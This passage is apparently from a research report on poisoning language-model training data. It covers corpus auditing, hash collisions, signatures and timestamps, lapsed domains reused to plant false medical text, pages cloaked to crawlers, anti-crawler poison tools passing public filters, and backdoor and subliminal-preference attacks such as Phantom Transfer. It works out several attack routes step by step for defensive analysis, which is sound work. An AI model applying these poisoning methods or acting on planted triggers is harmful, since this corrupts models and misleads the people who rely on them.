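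A curator could still sign for one filter and run another. If the filter always gives the same result for the same page, an auditor can test the claim by running it again on a sample. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 documents at random. If someone has tampered with 1% of the corpus, the chance of missing every bad document is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000. But if the corpus has a billion documents and an insider has added only 250, which was enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the chance of finding even one is

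1,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000.

Sampling therefore catches a curator who ran the wrong software but almost certainly misses a careful poisoner. To catch the poisoner, the auditor would have to trace every document back to a page in the crawl and repeat its processing. Removing duplicates is even harder to audit, because whether a page is kept depends on all the others.

### What Common Crawl and dataset hosts provide

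Common Crawl already publishes fingerprints of the pages it captures. According to *CDXJ Index*, its guide to looking up individual pages, each index entry contains a "digest", the SHA-1 hash of the captured content. The archive file repeats that hash and adds another for the whole server response. A developer can fetch a single page from the archive, recalculate its hash and compare it with the recorded one.

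A small difference is enough to change a digest. In the guide's example, the October 2025 crawl captured Common Crawl's "Get started" page twice in two days, at addresses that differ only in the "www". The two compressed records differ in length by 20 bytes, and their digests are completely different. Common Crawl also truncates pages at 5 mebibytes (1 mebibyte before March 2025), so a publisher's hash of a longer page would not match the stored copy even if nobody had altered it.

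The main weakness is that Common Crawl distributes the digests from the same storage as the pages, and the sample record in the guide has no signature. An intruder who could rewrite the archive could probably rewrite the digests as well. The digests still work well for detecting damaged files and bad copies from other sources, as long as the developer gets the index from Common Crawl.

Few people seem to check Common Crawl's digests. According to Common Crawl's *Announcing the First Stable Release of CC-Downloader* (2026), the ten most used download programs fetched about 411 pebibytes between February 2025 and June 2026. A third of that went through python-requests, a general-purpose tool that has no built-in check for these digests. Common Crawl's own downloader accounted for about 3%, and the announcement describes how it retries failed downloads but doesn't mention a hash check. Developers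 can check the files afterwards with a separate program, but nobody reports how many do.

As a stronger check, Common Crawl has planned to publish hashes of its data on a blockchain so that anyone could verify copies "no matter where they're stored or used" (Common Crawl, 2025). In December 2024 its partner Constellation Network, a blockchain company, announced the launch of a blockchain that would hold an "immutable archive" of crawl data (*Constellation Network and Common Crawl provide secure validation of AI training data*, a press release published by The Defiant). Four months later, Common Crawl (2025) still described this as future work and expected to deliver it later that year. No headline on its blog from August 2025 to the release of the October 2026 crawl announces that it has done so.

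The need has grown since then because Common Crawl's data is now officially hosted in more than one place. In 2026, Common Crawl began putting some crawls on Hugging Face as an experiment. Hugging Face, which also hosts FineWeb, keeps ordinary datasets in a version-control system that records a SHA-256 hash for each large file and lets developers request a specific past version. A developer who records the version and its hashes can later check whether the files have changed. But a dataset's owner can replace its history, and no independent witness keeps a copy of the old history.

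### Why SHA-1 matters when the attacker writes the page

nclarkekb (2022), in *SHA256 or SHA-256?*, asked other developers of web-archive software how to label hashes. A year later the discussion turned to whether SHA-1, which Common Crawl uses, is still good enough. That depends on who wrote the page.

An intruder who wants to alter someone else's page undetected has to find new text that matches the page's existing hash. Nobody knows how to do this for SHA-1, so Common Crawl's digests would still expose the change. One participant noted that finding such a match remains impractical even for MD2, a much weaker function.

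An attacker who writes the page himself has an easier job. He only needs two texts with the same hash, and he can adjust both of them until they match. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. In October 2015 researchers showed that SHA-1 collisions were within reach, and the first actual collision followed in February 2017. The attack would go like this:

1. The attacker prepares a harmless page and a poisoned page with the same SHA-1 hash. The filler that makes them match can go in the page code, which readers don't see.
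2. He publishes the harmless page. Common Crawl stores it with its digest, and perhaps a reviewer looks at it and approves it.
3. He replaces the harmless page with the poisoned one in a copy of the archive. The digest still matches.

The last step is difficult because controlling a website doesn't give an attacker access to Common Crawl's stored copy. He would have to break into the storage or persuade developers to download the crawl from him. He needs to do neither with an image list, since each developer fetches the picture from his site. That makes MD5 a poor choice for img2dataset's sample command. MD5 would still stop someone who bought an expired domain, because he didn't make the original picture, but it wouldn't stop someone who got his own harmless picture onto the list and had a poisoned one with the same hash ready.

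One developer in the discussion first suggested that collisions might not matter because digests aren't signatures, but conceded the point after another described how an attacker could put one version of a page into an archive and show visitors a different one with the same hash. The participants liked the idea of recording a second, stronger hash next to the old one, but the standard for archive files didn't allow it, and they expected some existing software to break. That standard was published in August 2017, half a year after the first SHA-1 collision, and still described SHA-1 as "a strong digest function".

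Common Crawl could publish SHA-256 hashes without waiting for a new standard. It could put them in a separate file, which for the October 2026 crawl would take up about 69 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the crawl itself, or it could publish only the root of a hash tree. Either way, it would have to compute the new hashes from the pages themselves, because a tree or blockchain entry built from the existing SHA-1 digests would have the same weakness they do.

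### Poison that was there at the first capture

If someone plants a false medical claim in the comments under a recipe a month before Common Crawl copies the page, every later check will pass, no matter how many trees, witnesses and signed records are added. An attacker who gets 250 such pages into a corpus will have, for each page, a valid one-kilobyte proof that it is in the corpus.

Earlier captures of the recipe don't establish whether someone tampered with it, because legitimate pages change too. The NSA and its partners quote Carlini and colleagues, who write that there is "no realistic bound" on how much web pages may change between versions, so a large change is weak evidence about whether to trust the page.

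A sealed archive also makes poisoned pages harder to remove. In PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, Common Crawl says it struggles to delete content because it can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. The same applies to poisoned pages, so developers have to exclude them using a separate list of known bad pages. With a hash tree, the curator could delete a page's text but keep its hash, and the proofs for all the other pages would still work. But anyone who had already downloaded the crawl would still have the poisoned page.

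## Can a web page prove who published it and when?

Almost no web page contains anything that would let a developer confirm, a year later, which site served it or on what date. Several technologies can supply part of that proof. Few publishers use the ones that require their participation, and the ones a crawler could use alone are either very expensive or require the developer to trust the crawler. Some cruder checks that need no signature, such as noticing that a website has a new owner, may be more useful for training data.

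### Why encryption leaves no proof behind

When a web address begins with "https", the browser and the site use an encryption protocol called TLS. The site presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key, so the visitor knows which domain is answering. The browser and the site then agree on a new shared secret for that visit. The site uses this secret to calculate a short code for everything it sends, and the browser repeats the calculation to check that nobody changed the text on the way.

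A toy example shows why the code is useless as evidence later. The pharmacist's website sends the text "take with milk". The text's fingerprint is 142, the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet. The site adds the shared secret, 500, to get the code 642. The visitor's browser does the same sum, also gets 642, and accepts the page. But the visitor knows the secret too, so he could write "take with wine" (148), add 500, and claim that the site sent him that text with the code 648. Nobody else could tell which message came from the pharmacist.

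TLS guarantees the authenticity of data only to the two ends of the connection, according to TLSNotary, an open-source project that tries to close this gap. The FOSDEM talk summary *Liberate Your User Data with zkTLS* notes that applications often fall back on screenshots and saved page code, which are easy to fake.

Developers who train on this data therefore have to trust Common Crawl's account of what two billion pages contained. That may be good enough, since Common Crawl has a long track record and no obvious reason to lie. Such trust is riskier if a crawl comes from an unknown source, or if an intruder has broken into an archive and added a page that its supposed publisher never served.

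### Signatures from the publisher

The most direct way for a website to prove it published a page is to sign what it sends. *Signed exchanges*, from web.dev, describes a format in which a site signs a browser's request and its own response, so anyone can confirm where the page came from, however they got their copy. A crawler could store the signature with the page, and a developer could check it without trusting the crawler.

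The publisher has to get a special certificate and set up its server to sign pages. Only browsers built on Chromium, such as Chrome and Edge, support the format. They accept each signature for at most seven days, because the format was designed to make pages load faster, not to preserve evidence.

Few publishers adopted signed HTTP exchanges, even though they promised faster pages. Google Trust Services, Google's certificate business, announced in *Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026* (2026) that it would stop issuing certificates for them because the standard "was not widely adopted". A new scheme that benefited only AI developers would presumably do worse, unless somebody paid publishers to join.

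Content Credentials, which the NSA and its partners discuss, have been more widely adopted. A credential is a signed set of statements about who or what made a media file, when, and how it was edited, and a hash ties it to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, and that Adobe's software and some image generators now attach credentials too.

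According to C2PA (2026), more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. That is a count of organisations, so we can't tell from it how many web pages carry a credential. The number is probably tiny for text, because C2PA announced support for plain text documents only in February 2026.

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three ways to attach a credential to text:

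- **Invisible characters** at the end of the text, which survive copying and pasting.
- **A marked block** inside a comment or header, for files such as source code.
- **A link or script** in the part of a web page's code that readers don't see.

Encypher sells services for signing text, so it has an interest in the standard's success, but the library itself is free.

None of these methods fits easily into a curation pipeline. Extraction removes page code, including any credential stored there. Invisible characters might survive, but the extracted text would no longer match the hash of the original page. Somebody therefore has to check the credential before extraction and pass the result along with the text. Invisible characters also cause a problem when a writer pastes a signed passage into an article and then signs the article the same way. The text then contains two credentials, which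 Encypher's library reports as an error.

The credentials also prove less than people often assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds only two security claims in it: software that follows the standard can detect tampering with the credential, and it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a set of positions the hash doesn't cover. An attacker could put text inside that range without invalidating the credential. A developer can avoid the problem by discarding everything in the range before training, if the pipeline keeps track of the range.

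A bigger problem is that credentials are easy to lose. Taking a screenshot, re-encoding a file or uploading it to most platforms removes the credentials (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). A missing credential is therefore not evidence of tampering.

### Signatures from whoever fetched the page

If publishers won't sign their pages, the crawler can bring a witness. In TLSNotary's method, the crawler fetches a page with the help of a second computer, called a notary:

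1. The crawler and the notary connect to the site together, so that neither of them alone holds the secret that the site uses for its codes. They do the necessary calculations jointly, with a technique called secure multi-party computation.
2. The site sends the page as usual. The crawler can read it, but can't make up a different page with a valid code, because that would take the notary's share of the secret.
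3. The notary signs an attestation of the session. It sees only encrypted data and doesn't learn which site the crawler visited.
4. A developer later checks the notary's signature and the site's certificate.

The publisher doesn't have to do anything, which *ACTS* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2026) counts among the strengths of such systems. But a developer who reads the attestation years later has to trust the notary, since a notary that colluded with the crawler could help it fabricate a page. TLSNotary's claim that its protocol has no trust assumptions is fair only for someone who takes part in the connection.

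The method is also far too expensive for a whole crawl. TLSNotary's estimate for an upgrade planned for 2025 was about 25 megabytes of uploads per session, plus 10 for a typical request and 4 for a 100-kilobyte page:

25 + 10 + 4 = 39 megabytes.

Attesting all 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl would take about 84 petabytes, roughly 200 times the size of the crawl itself. An archive could attest a few thousand important pages or a random sample, but not every page.

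TLSNotary also has a compatibility problem because it supports TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. In April 2026, IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, noted that tools of this kind work only with TLS 1.2 or with part of its successor, TLS 1.3. HTTP Archive, which surveys the technology behind websites, reports that use of TLS 1.2 fell by another 4.5% in a year. Many sites that normally use the newer version still accept TLS 1.2, so the decline somewhat overstates the difficulty. TLSNotary is also unfinished, and PSE, the Ethereum research group behind it, scheduled its first production-ready release for the second half of 2026.

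A signed web archive takes far fewer resources to make because it has no witness. WACZ, a file format for captured web pages, includes a list of hashes for everything in the file. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* explains that this makes later changes detectable, and that the person who made the archive can also sign it. One signature on the list of hashes protects every page in the file.

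Kreymer, Cushman and Summers explain in *WACZ Signing and Verification* that the signature shows who captured the page and roughly when. It doesn't guarantee anything about what the web server sent, so a dishonest archivist could sign an invented page.

So far, signed archives have mostly served journalists, lawyers and fact-checkers. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) describes a tweet in an Associated Press article. Readers could check the tweet against a capture signed by Starling Lab, even if someone deleted the original. Harvard Library Innovation Lab has built the same kind of signing into Scoop, its tool for capturing single pages as evidence.

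Common Crawl could do something similar with almost no extra work by signing the root of a hash tree for each crawl. Users would still have to trust Common Crawl's record of what it collected, but nobody else could forge the signature without stealing the key.

### Proving when

A publisher or an archivist can write any date on a page. With a trusted timestamp, a third party vouches for the date. The archivist sends the page's hash to a timestamp service, which adds the time, signs both and sends them back. PageCrawl, a company that archives web pages, explains on its help page how to read such a timestamp, which contains the time, the name of the service and the hash.

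A trusted timestamp proves that a text existed no later than the stated time. It doesn't prove who wrote the text, whether it was new, or whether anyone had published it. WACZ signatures made with a website's certificate include a timestamp, and the checking software must confirm that the timestamp falls within ten minutes of the archivist's claimed creation date.

Timestamps are useful to a training corpus mainly because they protect old data. If Common Crawl had timestamped the root hash of each of its 2020 crawls in 2020, nobody could add a poisoned page to one today and pass it off as part of the original. One timestamp would cover every page in a crawl. C2PA also lets someone add a timestamp after signing, for example if a camera was offline when it took the picture, but that timestamp proves only that the signature existed by the later date.

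Timestamps also matter because keys become less secure as attacks improve. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents and human cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with legacy 1024-bit RSA keys and to recover the keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. In September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) had already described a forgery method that was practical against 1024-bit keys.

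Few people still sign with keys that short, but old archives may contain signatures made with them. Someone who can forge such a signature can write a page today, sign it with a publisher's old key and date it 2008. Genuine signatures from 2008 then lose their value too, because nobody can tell them from forgeries. A timestamp made in 2008 solves the problem by showing that a signature existed before anyone could have forged it.

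*Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, seems too optimistic in stating that signatures with trusted timestamps can be checked "indefinitely", because the keys that timestamp services sign with also become less secure over time. An archive has to get a new timestamp, from a service with a stronger key, before the old one can be forged.

Newer types of key can also lose trusted status quickly. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces a plan for Chrome to stop trusting certificate issuers that use P-256, a common type of key, from March 15, 2027. The change is part of a wider move to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. The WACZ checking procedure compares the signer's certificate with a list of trusted issuers. If that list follows Chrome's, a capture signed in 2025 could fail in April 2027 even though nobody has altered it. Software for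 checking archives should therefore use the list from the date of the timestamp, or it will raise false alarms.

### Checks that need no help from publishers

A developer can learn something about a page's origin from existing records. The simplest check is whether the domain has changed hands. Public registration records show a domain's registration date, which resets if the domain lapses completely and a new buyer registers it. The records usually hide the holder's name, so a private sale of a live domain may leave no visible trace except a move to a different hosting company, which honest owners also make.

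A new certificate is a poor clue that a website's publisher has changed. Certificates appear in public logs, so a new one is easy to see, but websites renew them every few months anyway.

Nobody seems to have measured how well ownership checks would find poison in a text crawl. The closest work is Carlini and colleagues' search of an image dataset. Its three harmless matches are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and without a real attack among them, they can't be used to estimate how often the check would catch one.

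Another check is to fetch the same page from several places. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself with every request, so a website can easily show it one text and human readers another. This helps an attacker, because readers can't report poisoned text they never see.

Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) describes a prototype for investigators who need evidence that will hold up in court. When a researcher captures a page, several institutions, such as Harvard's library lab and the Atlantic Council, capture it at the same moment and sign their copies. If the copies differ only in a pop-up banner, the investigator can explain the difference. The description gives no figures on how often copies disagree or why.

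Exposing a site that treats crawlers differently requires at least one visitor that looks like an ordinary reader. If every visitor is a well-known archive, the site can show them all the same false page. But a crawler that pretends to be a person also evades site owners who have chosen to block crawlers. Checking a small sample of pages this way would be easier to defend than a second, secret crawl of the whole web.

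A sample might be enough. Suppose 250 pages in a crawl show poison only to crawlers, and a checker fetches a random 1% of all pages again as an ordinary reader would. The chance of hitting at least one of the 250 is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

Finding one tampered page could lead the checker to the rest if they share a domain or a technique, but that page would be hard to recognise among false alarms. A 1% sample of the October crawl is 21.6 million pages. If even 1% of honest pages differ between visits, because of news updates or regional versions, the checker gets 216,000 false alarms. Comparing only the extracted text would remove some of them, but it isn't clear from Starling Lab's prototype how many.

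The last check is to compare a page with older copies. Honest pages change too, so a single difference is weak evidence, but a change across a whole site is stronger evidence, for instance when a village choir's website turns into a collection of medical advice. A developer could also accept only text that appears in two captures several months apart. This would filter out poison that an intruder added and the site's owner soon removed. It would be less effective than the similar delay proposed for Wikipedia, because most websites have no editors looking for vandalism, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps poisoned text on his own site for months. It would also exclude every page less than a few months old.

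### A pharmacist's domain changes hands

Suppose the pharmacist retires and stops paying for her domain. A few months later, a stranger registers it, gets a free certificate and puts up a copy of her old site with one line changed from "take with milk" to "take with wine". Common Crawl then crawls the altered copy.

| Check | Does it notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Website encryption | No | The certificate is valid, and the stranger does control the domain |
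| Signed web response | No | The stranger can sign with his own certificate |
| Content Credentials | Only if she used to sign her pages | Her signature has gone, or another signer has replaced it |
| Attestation of the session | No | The domain name and certificate are genuine |
| Timestamp or signed archive | No | Both correctly record what the site now contains |
| Registration records | Probably | The registration date is new, because she let the domain lapse |
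| Fetching from several places | No | Everyone gets the same page, unless he shows the change only to crawlers |
| Comparison with an older copy | Yes | The old copy says "milk" |

Most of the cryptography cannot prove who published a page and when, because it proves something else. According to TLSNotary, its proof contains the domain name and a key that a certificate ties to that name. Neither that proof nor an ordinary certificate contains anything about the person behind the domain.

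The two checks most likely to detect the change both rely on the site's history. Signatures still help indirectly, because a signed and timestamped capture from before the sale gives the developer a trustworthy older copy. But the checks would give the same result if an honest colleague had bought the domain and changed "milk" to "food".

A developer could still act on the warning without investigating it, by excluding everything from a domain for a year after it changes hands. This would throw away some honest data, but that matters less for web text than for a list of captioned images, because pipelines such as Dolma 3's already discard about 95% of pages. The stranger could wait out the year, but he would have to pay for the domain and keep it looking harmless in the meantime. If he had broken into the pharmacist's server instead of buying her domain, the registration records would show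 no change.

### Comments, lies and unsigned pages

If the pharmacist signed her pages, her signature would cover everything her server sent, including strangers' comments. The injected comments that Graf and colleagues studied would then carry a valid signature from a respectable site, which is arguably worse than no signature.

She could avoid this by signing only her article and not the comments. The dataset builder would then have to keep the signed part and drop the rest, or at least treat the rest with more suspicion. Existing pipelines don't do this, though it isn't technically hard. The objection is a good reason not to sign whole pages, but not a reason to avoid signing articles.

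The objection that publishers can sign false information is harder to answer. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that Content Credentials do not show whether the information in them is true. The Pravda network could validly sign all 3.6 million articles it published in 2024.

A signature makes a liar accountable only as long as he keeps using the same key. A developer who finds one false article can remove everything else signed with that key, even if it appeared under different domain names, but a propagandist can switch to a new key and certificate for almost nothing. An honest publisher wants to keep the key that carries its reputation. Signatures are therefore much better for recognising sources that a developer already trusts than for catching ones to avoid.

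Nearly all text on the web is unsigned. Developers who accepted only signed pages would have too little text to train a large model. If they also accept unsigned pages, an attacker can get a page accepted without signing it.

Signatures could still help a little. For example, a developer could give more weight to signed sources on subjects such as medicine, where poisoned data would do the most harm. If someone kept a public record of which sites sign their pages, a missing signature could also reveal tampering. Without that record, a page whose signature an attacker has removed looks like one that was never signed.

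### What about anonymous writers?

If developers preferred signed text, or a law required signatures, people who can't safely put their names to what they write might have to choose between exposure and being ignored. They include dissidents, whistleblowers, and patients who discuss an illness on a forum. Models would learn less from these people, who often know things that nobody writes under their own name.

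A signature doesn't have to name the signer. Kreymer and colleagues include an anonymous signature, which contains a public key but no identity. It can show that the same person signed two texts. A crawler or an archive can also sign a page without involving the writer.

This answers most of the objection as long as signing is voluntary. Using one anonymous key for years is still risky, because if one careless post reveals the writer's identity, everything signed with that key can be traced to them. A cautious writer would change keys often and so lose the reputation that made the key useful to a developer.

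A compulsory real-name system would be much worse, and it probably wouldn't stop the attackers it was meant for. The Social Design Agency, which planned 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, is a company that governments already know by name. It could sign pages through a newly registered firm or pay someone else to sign them. An ordinary person with a story that is dangerous to publish has fewer ways around such a rule.

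## Can poison be found by inspecting the text?

Inspection catches crude poison but often misses fluent poison. The filters that dataset builders already use remove most gibberish and most machine-made mazes, because these look unlike ordinary writing. The same filters let faulty code through about as often as ordinary code. More careful checks include having a language model judge each document or comparing its claims with a trusted reference. The ones researchers have tested make too many mistakes to pick out a few hundred poisoned documents among a billion.

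### What the filters measure

No step in a typical curation pipeline checks whether a page is true. The steps measure things that a computer can work out cheaply for billions of pages:

- Language: a small classifier estimates which language the page is in. Dolma 3's pipeline keeps a page if the classifier puts the probability of English above 65% and the page contains at least two very common words, such as "the".
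- Punctuation and shape: rules of thumb reject pages that are too short, have too many symbols, or consist mostly of "words" without a letter in them. C4's pipeline also drops lines that don't end in a punctuation mark.
- Repetition: a page that keeps repeating the same lines or phrases fails.
- Duplicates: the pipeline removes pages that are nearly identical to other pages.
- Predictability: a small language model measures how easily it can guess each next word. Researchers use this test, but the public pipelines discussed here leave it out.
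- Learned quality: a classifier trained on examples of good pages gives each new page a score.

A web page can receive a high quality score even when it contains an absurd claim. In a simulation, Graf and colleagues had a language model write a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, then inserted it into a web page. The page's quality score was about 300 times the minimum that Dolma 3's pipeline required for its topic.

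### Three tools built against crawlers

Zhang and colleagues ran the output of three real anti-AI tools through public pipelines. One was Nepenthes, the maze program behind the nonsense page in FineWeb. It picks each word from those that followed the previous few words in a sample text, so short phrases look normal but whole sentences mean nothing. Another maze program, Iocaine, produces pages with titles, metadata and links but no article. Both are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time. When the researchers crawled their own copy of Iocaine, they stopped after 1,500 requests with 5,053 new addresses still unvisited. A matched site with a fixed number of pages ran out of pages after 395 requests.

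Futurism reported that Poison Fountain is meant to get crawlers to collect data that sabotages AI models. It also reported, citing a source who spoke to The Register, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The developer's server generates a new document for every request, and other website owners can set up their servers to forward requests from AI crawlers to it. The documents read like technical manuals, news stories or source code, but contain planted mistakes.

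Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and drew a sample of 322 to find out how many really contained mistakes. Three researchers read every response in the sample, looking for false claims, broken logic, software functions that don't exist and real functions used wrongly. They found at least one defect in 219 responses, or 68.0%. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text.

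One news story described a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, and a programming guide referred to Python 3.20. Neither the team nor that version of Python exists. Code meant to save data stored "nothing" whenever there was a value to store. Broken logic like this was the most common defect in text and nearly the most common in code. It is hard to spot because each line looks fine on its own.

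### What got through

The filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. It also barely reduced the share of defective code among the audited Poison Fountain documents, from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after.

Results for text varied much more. The table gives the share of documents that each pipeline kept:

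| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The last row is low partly because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. Of the pages that passed a language filter, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. So FineWeb's filters removed Poison Fountain text more often than ordinary English pages, while C4's removed it slightly less often.

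A single rule, that most words must contain a letter, accounts for 97.2% of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain text, so its better result had little to do with the planted mistakes. Technical manuals tend to break this rule whether or not they are accurate, because they are full of numbers and symbols. The pipeline kept 1.6% of Poison Fountain's imitation manuals and only 0.3% of genuine ones.

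The learned classifiers did no better at detecting poison. On its own, DCLM-baseline's classifier would have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. It also approved 89.7% of Iocaine's lists of links, which only earlier steps in the pipeline removed. A predictability test would have removed about 99% of the Nepenthes pages once the researchers had stripped out the page code. But it would have favoured Poison Fountain text, which was more predictable than FineWeb's own.

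Small changes of format can affect whether a filter keeps a page more than the content does. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the distinct pages that Common Crawl had stored from a blogger's homemade maze. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied the maze's page format and filled it with their own nonsense. The pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% when the paragraphs did not end with a full stop or similar mark. Anyone running a maze could add or remove these marks in minutes.

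The researchers also tried three published poisoning attacks already known to affect models. The survival rates of the poisoned documents and their clean originals never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Poison sometimes made a document more likely to survive, for example by replacing a model's brief refusal with a long, fluent answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters select documents by form, not correctness. The results for code and the full-stop experiment strongly support this. The low survival of Poison Fountain text in two of the pipelines is therefore little reassurance, since its developer could probably get more text through by generating fewer imitation manuals.

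### What has reached public datasets

Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for web addresses where people said they were running such tools. They found eight and looked them up in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. Three had contributed 564 distinct documents of tool output: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's maze and 14 from Poison Fountain. This count excludes another 4,353 documents that Common Crawl had stored from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which nobody had disclosed on Reddit.

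These numbers are tiny compared with two billion pages a month, and every captured address belonged to the developer of the tool concerned. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in Common Crawl. The study therefore provides no evidence that Poison Fountain has spread through other people's websites, though it can't rule that out. Searching the web for Poison Fountain's known mistakes wouldn't help, because every confirmed mistake appeared only once in the 2,000 documents.

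The single Nepenthes page in FineWeb is about what the survival rates predict. The crawl it came from had captured 34 maze pages, and FineWeb's pipeline keeps 3.0% of such pages:

34 × 0.03 ≈ 1.

FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain's release that December, so its absence from the dataset means nothing.

The study covers only public pipelines, and AI companies may have better filters. The code result also assumes that somebody uploads Poison Fountain's code to public repositories. One tool, Slopinator, automates this, but the study doesn't measure how much of the code has reached repositories that way.

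The researchers also didn't train a model on any of the output, so the harm it would do is unknown. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor probably doesn't apply, because those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's output contains a different mistake each time. A few hundred unrelated mistakes would probably have little effect on a model trained on billions of pages, most of which already contain mistakes.

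### A million false alarms

Even a very good detector would struggle with a backdoor, because the poisoned documents are so rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A detector catches 99% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the clean ones. It would flag:

- 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents
- 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

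Anyone reviewing the flagged documents would have to read

1,000,000 ÷ 248 ≈ 4,000 clean documents for each poisoned one.

At a minute per document, the review would take one person about eight years. A large AI company could afford that. But reviewers who see 4,000 harmless documents for every bad one would soon stop reading carefully, and a minute may not be enough to find a subtle fault.

A second detector could shorten the list. If it had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, it would leave about 1,000 clean documents and 245 poisoned ones, or about four to one. In practice, the two would probably make many of the same mistakes, since a document odd enough to confuse one detector is likely to confuse another.

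The developer could also skip the review and delete everything flagged. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, far less than the pipeline's ordinary filters remove. False alarms therefore matter much more to someone who wants to know whether an attack has happened, or who is behind it, than to someone who only wants a cleaner dataset. However, the small total could hide a disproportionate loss of one kind of text if the false alarms fall mainly on it, as they did with technical manuals.

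An attacker can also make up for the deletions by planting more poisoned documents. To have 250 left, he needs only 500 if the detector removes half of them, but 25,000 if it removes 99%, which is a serious obstacle.

### Asking a language model to judge

The detectors that researchers have tested are much less accurate than the one in this example. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects in the Poison Fountain sample, using the same instructions as their human readers. The best model agreed with the human verdict on 80% of the documents, compared with the 68% it would have scored by calling every document defective.

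Judging by its figures, the best model, Kimi-K2, flagged nearly a fifth of the documents in which people had found nothing wrong. At that rate it would raise almost 200 million false alarms in a corpus of a billion documents. The real number would probably be lower, because ordinary web pages don't resemble Poison Fountain's output as closely as those documents did. Three of the models came close to the correct overall defect rate, but they flagged different documents than the human readers did. All six models missed broken logic more often than people did, because finding it requires following a whole document.

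These were mostly small or older models. The strongest models of late 2026 would very likely do better, but they cost more to run, which matters when checking a billion documents.

In a different test, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that developers use to adjust a model after its main training. The search found every document containing a standard backdoor, marked by the strange word "BadMagick", but it also flagged 7.8% of the documents in a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag 78 million documents in a web corpus of a billion.

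The same judge almost completely missed a subtler attack. The researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary questions briefly, then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. The remaining answers, such as a temperature converted to Fahrenheit, looked harmless, but other models trained on them still picked up the preference. Even with a full description of the attack, the judge found at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. After training on the data that passed this check, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data.

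This is a warning for developers who download ready-made question-and-answer datasets. It applies less to web pages, because the effect depended on the share of poisoned data, and nearly all the data in these tests was poisoned. Someone with a few hundred pages in a web corpus could not come close to that share.

### Running code and checking facts

Code is easier to check than prose because a computer can test some of it automatically, but the easiest tests don't help detect Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.7% of its code followed the grammar of its programming language. Only 3.0% of it tried to load a component that couldn't be found, compared with 10.0% of the real code in The Stack, a public code dataset. A filter based on missing components would remove a larger share of the real code than of the poison.

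Running the code would be a stronger test, but a program can run without an error message and still be wrong. Every command in the faulty saving code, for example, is valid. A test that saved a value, loaded it again and compared the two would expose the fault, but someone who knows what the program is supposed to do has to write it. Many pieces of code on the web are fragments that can't run on their own, and the rest need an isolated computer in case they are malicious.

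Zhang and colleagues recommend checking program behaviour, but their automated tests covered only grammar and names, so the study doesn't show how much poison behaviour checks would catch. These checks look most practical for complete projects that come with their own tests. Even then, an attacker who publishes the whole project can write tests that the faulty code passes.

A developer needs a reference to check factual claims against. Medicine has good ones, and Alber and colleagues tried using one in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where they work, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a well-known training dataset, by adding false medical articles written by AI. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the data made harmful medical answers significantly more likely. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review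 of medical uses of language models, reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

The team then compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of the content it flagged was harmful.

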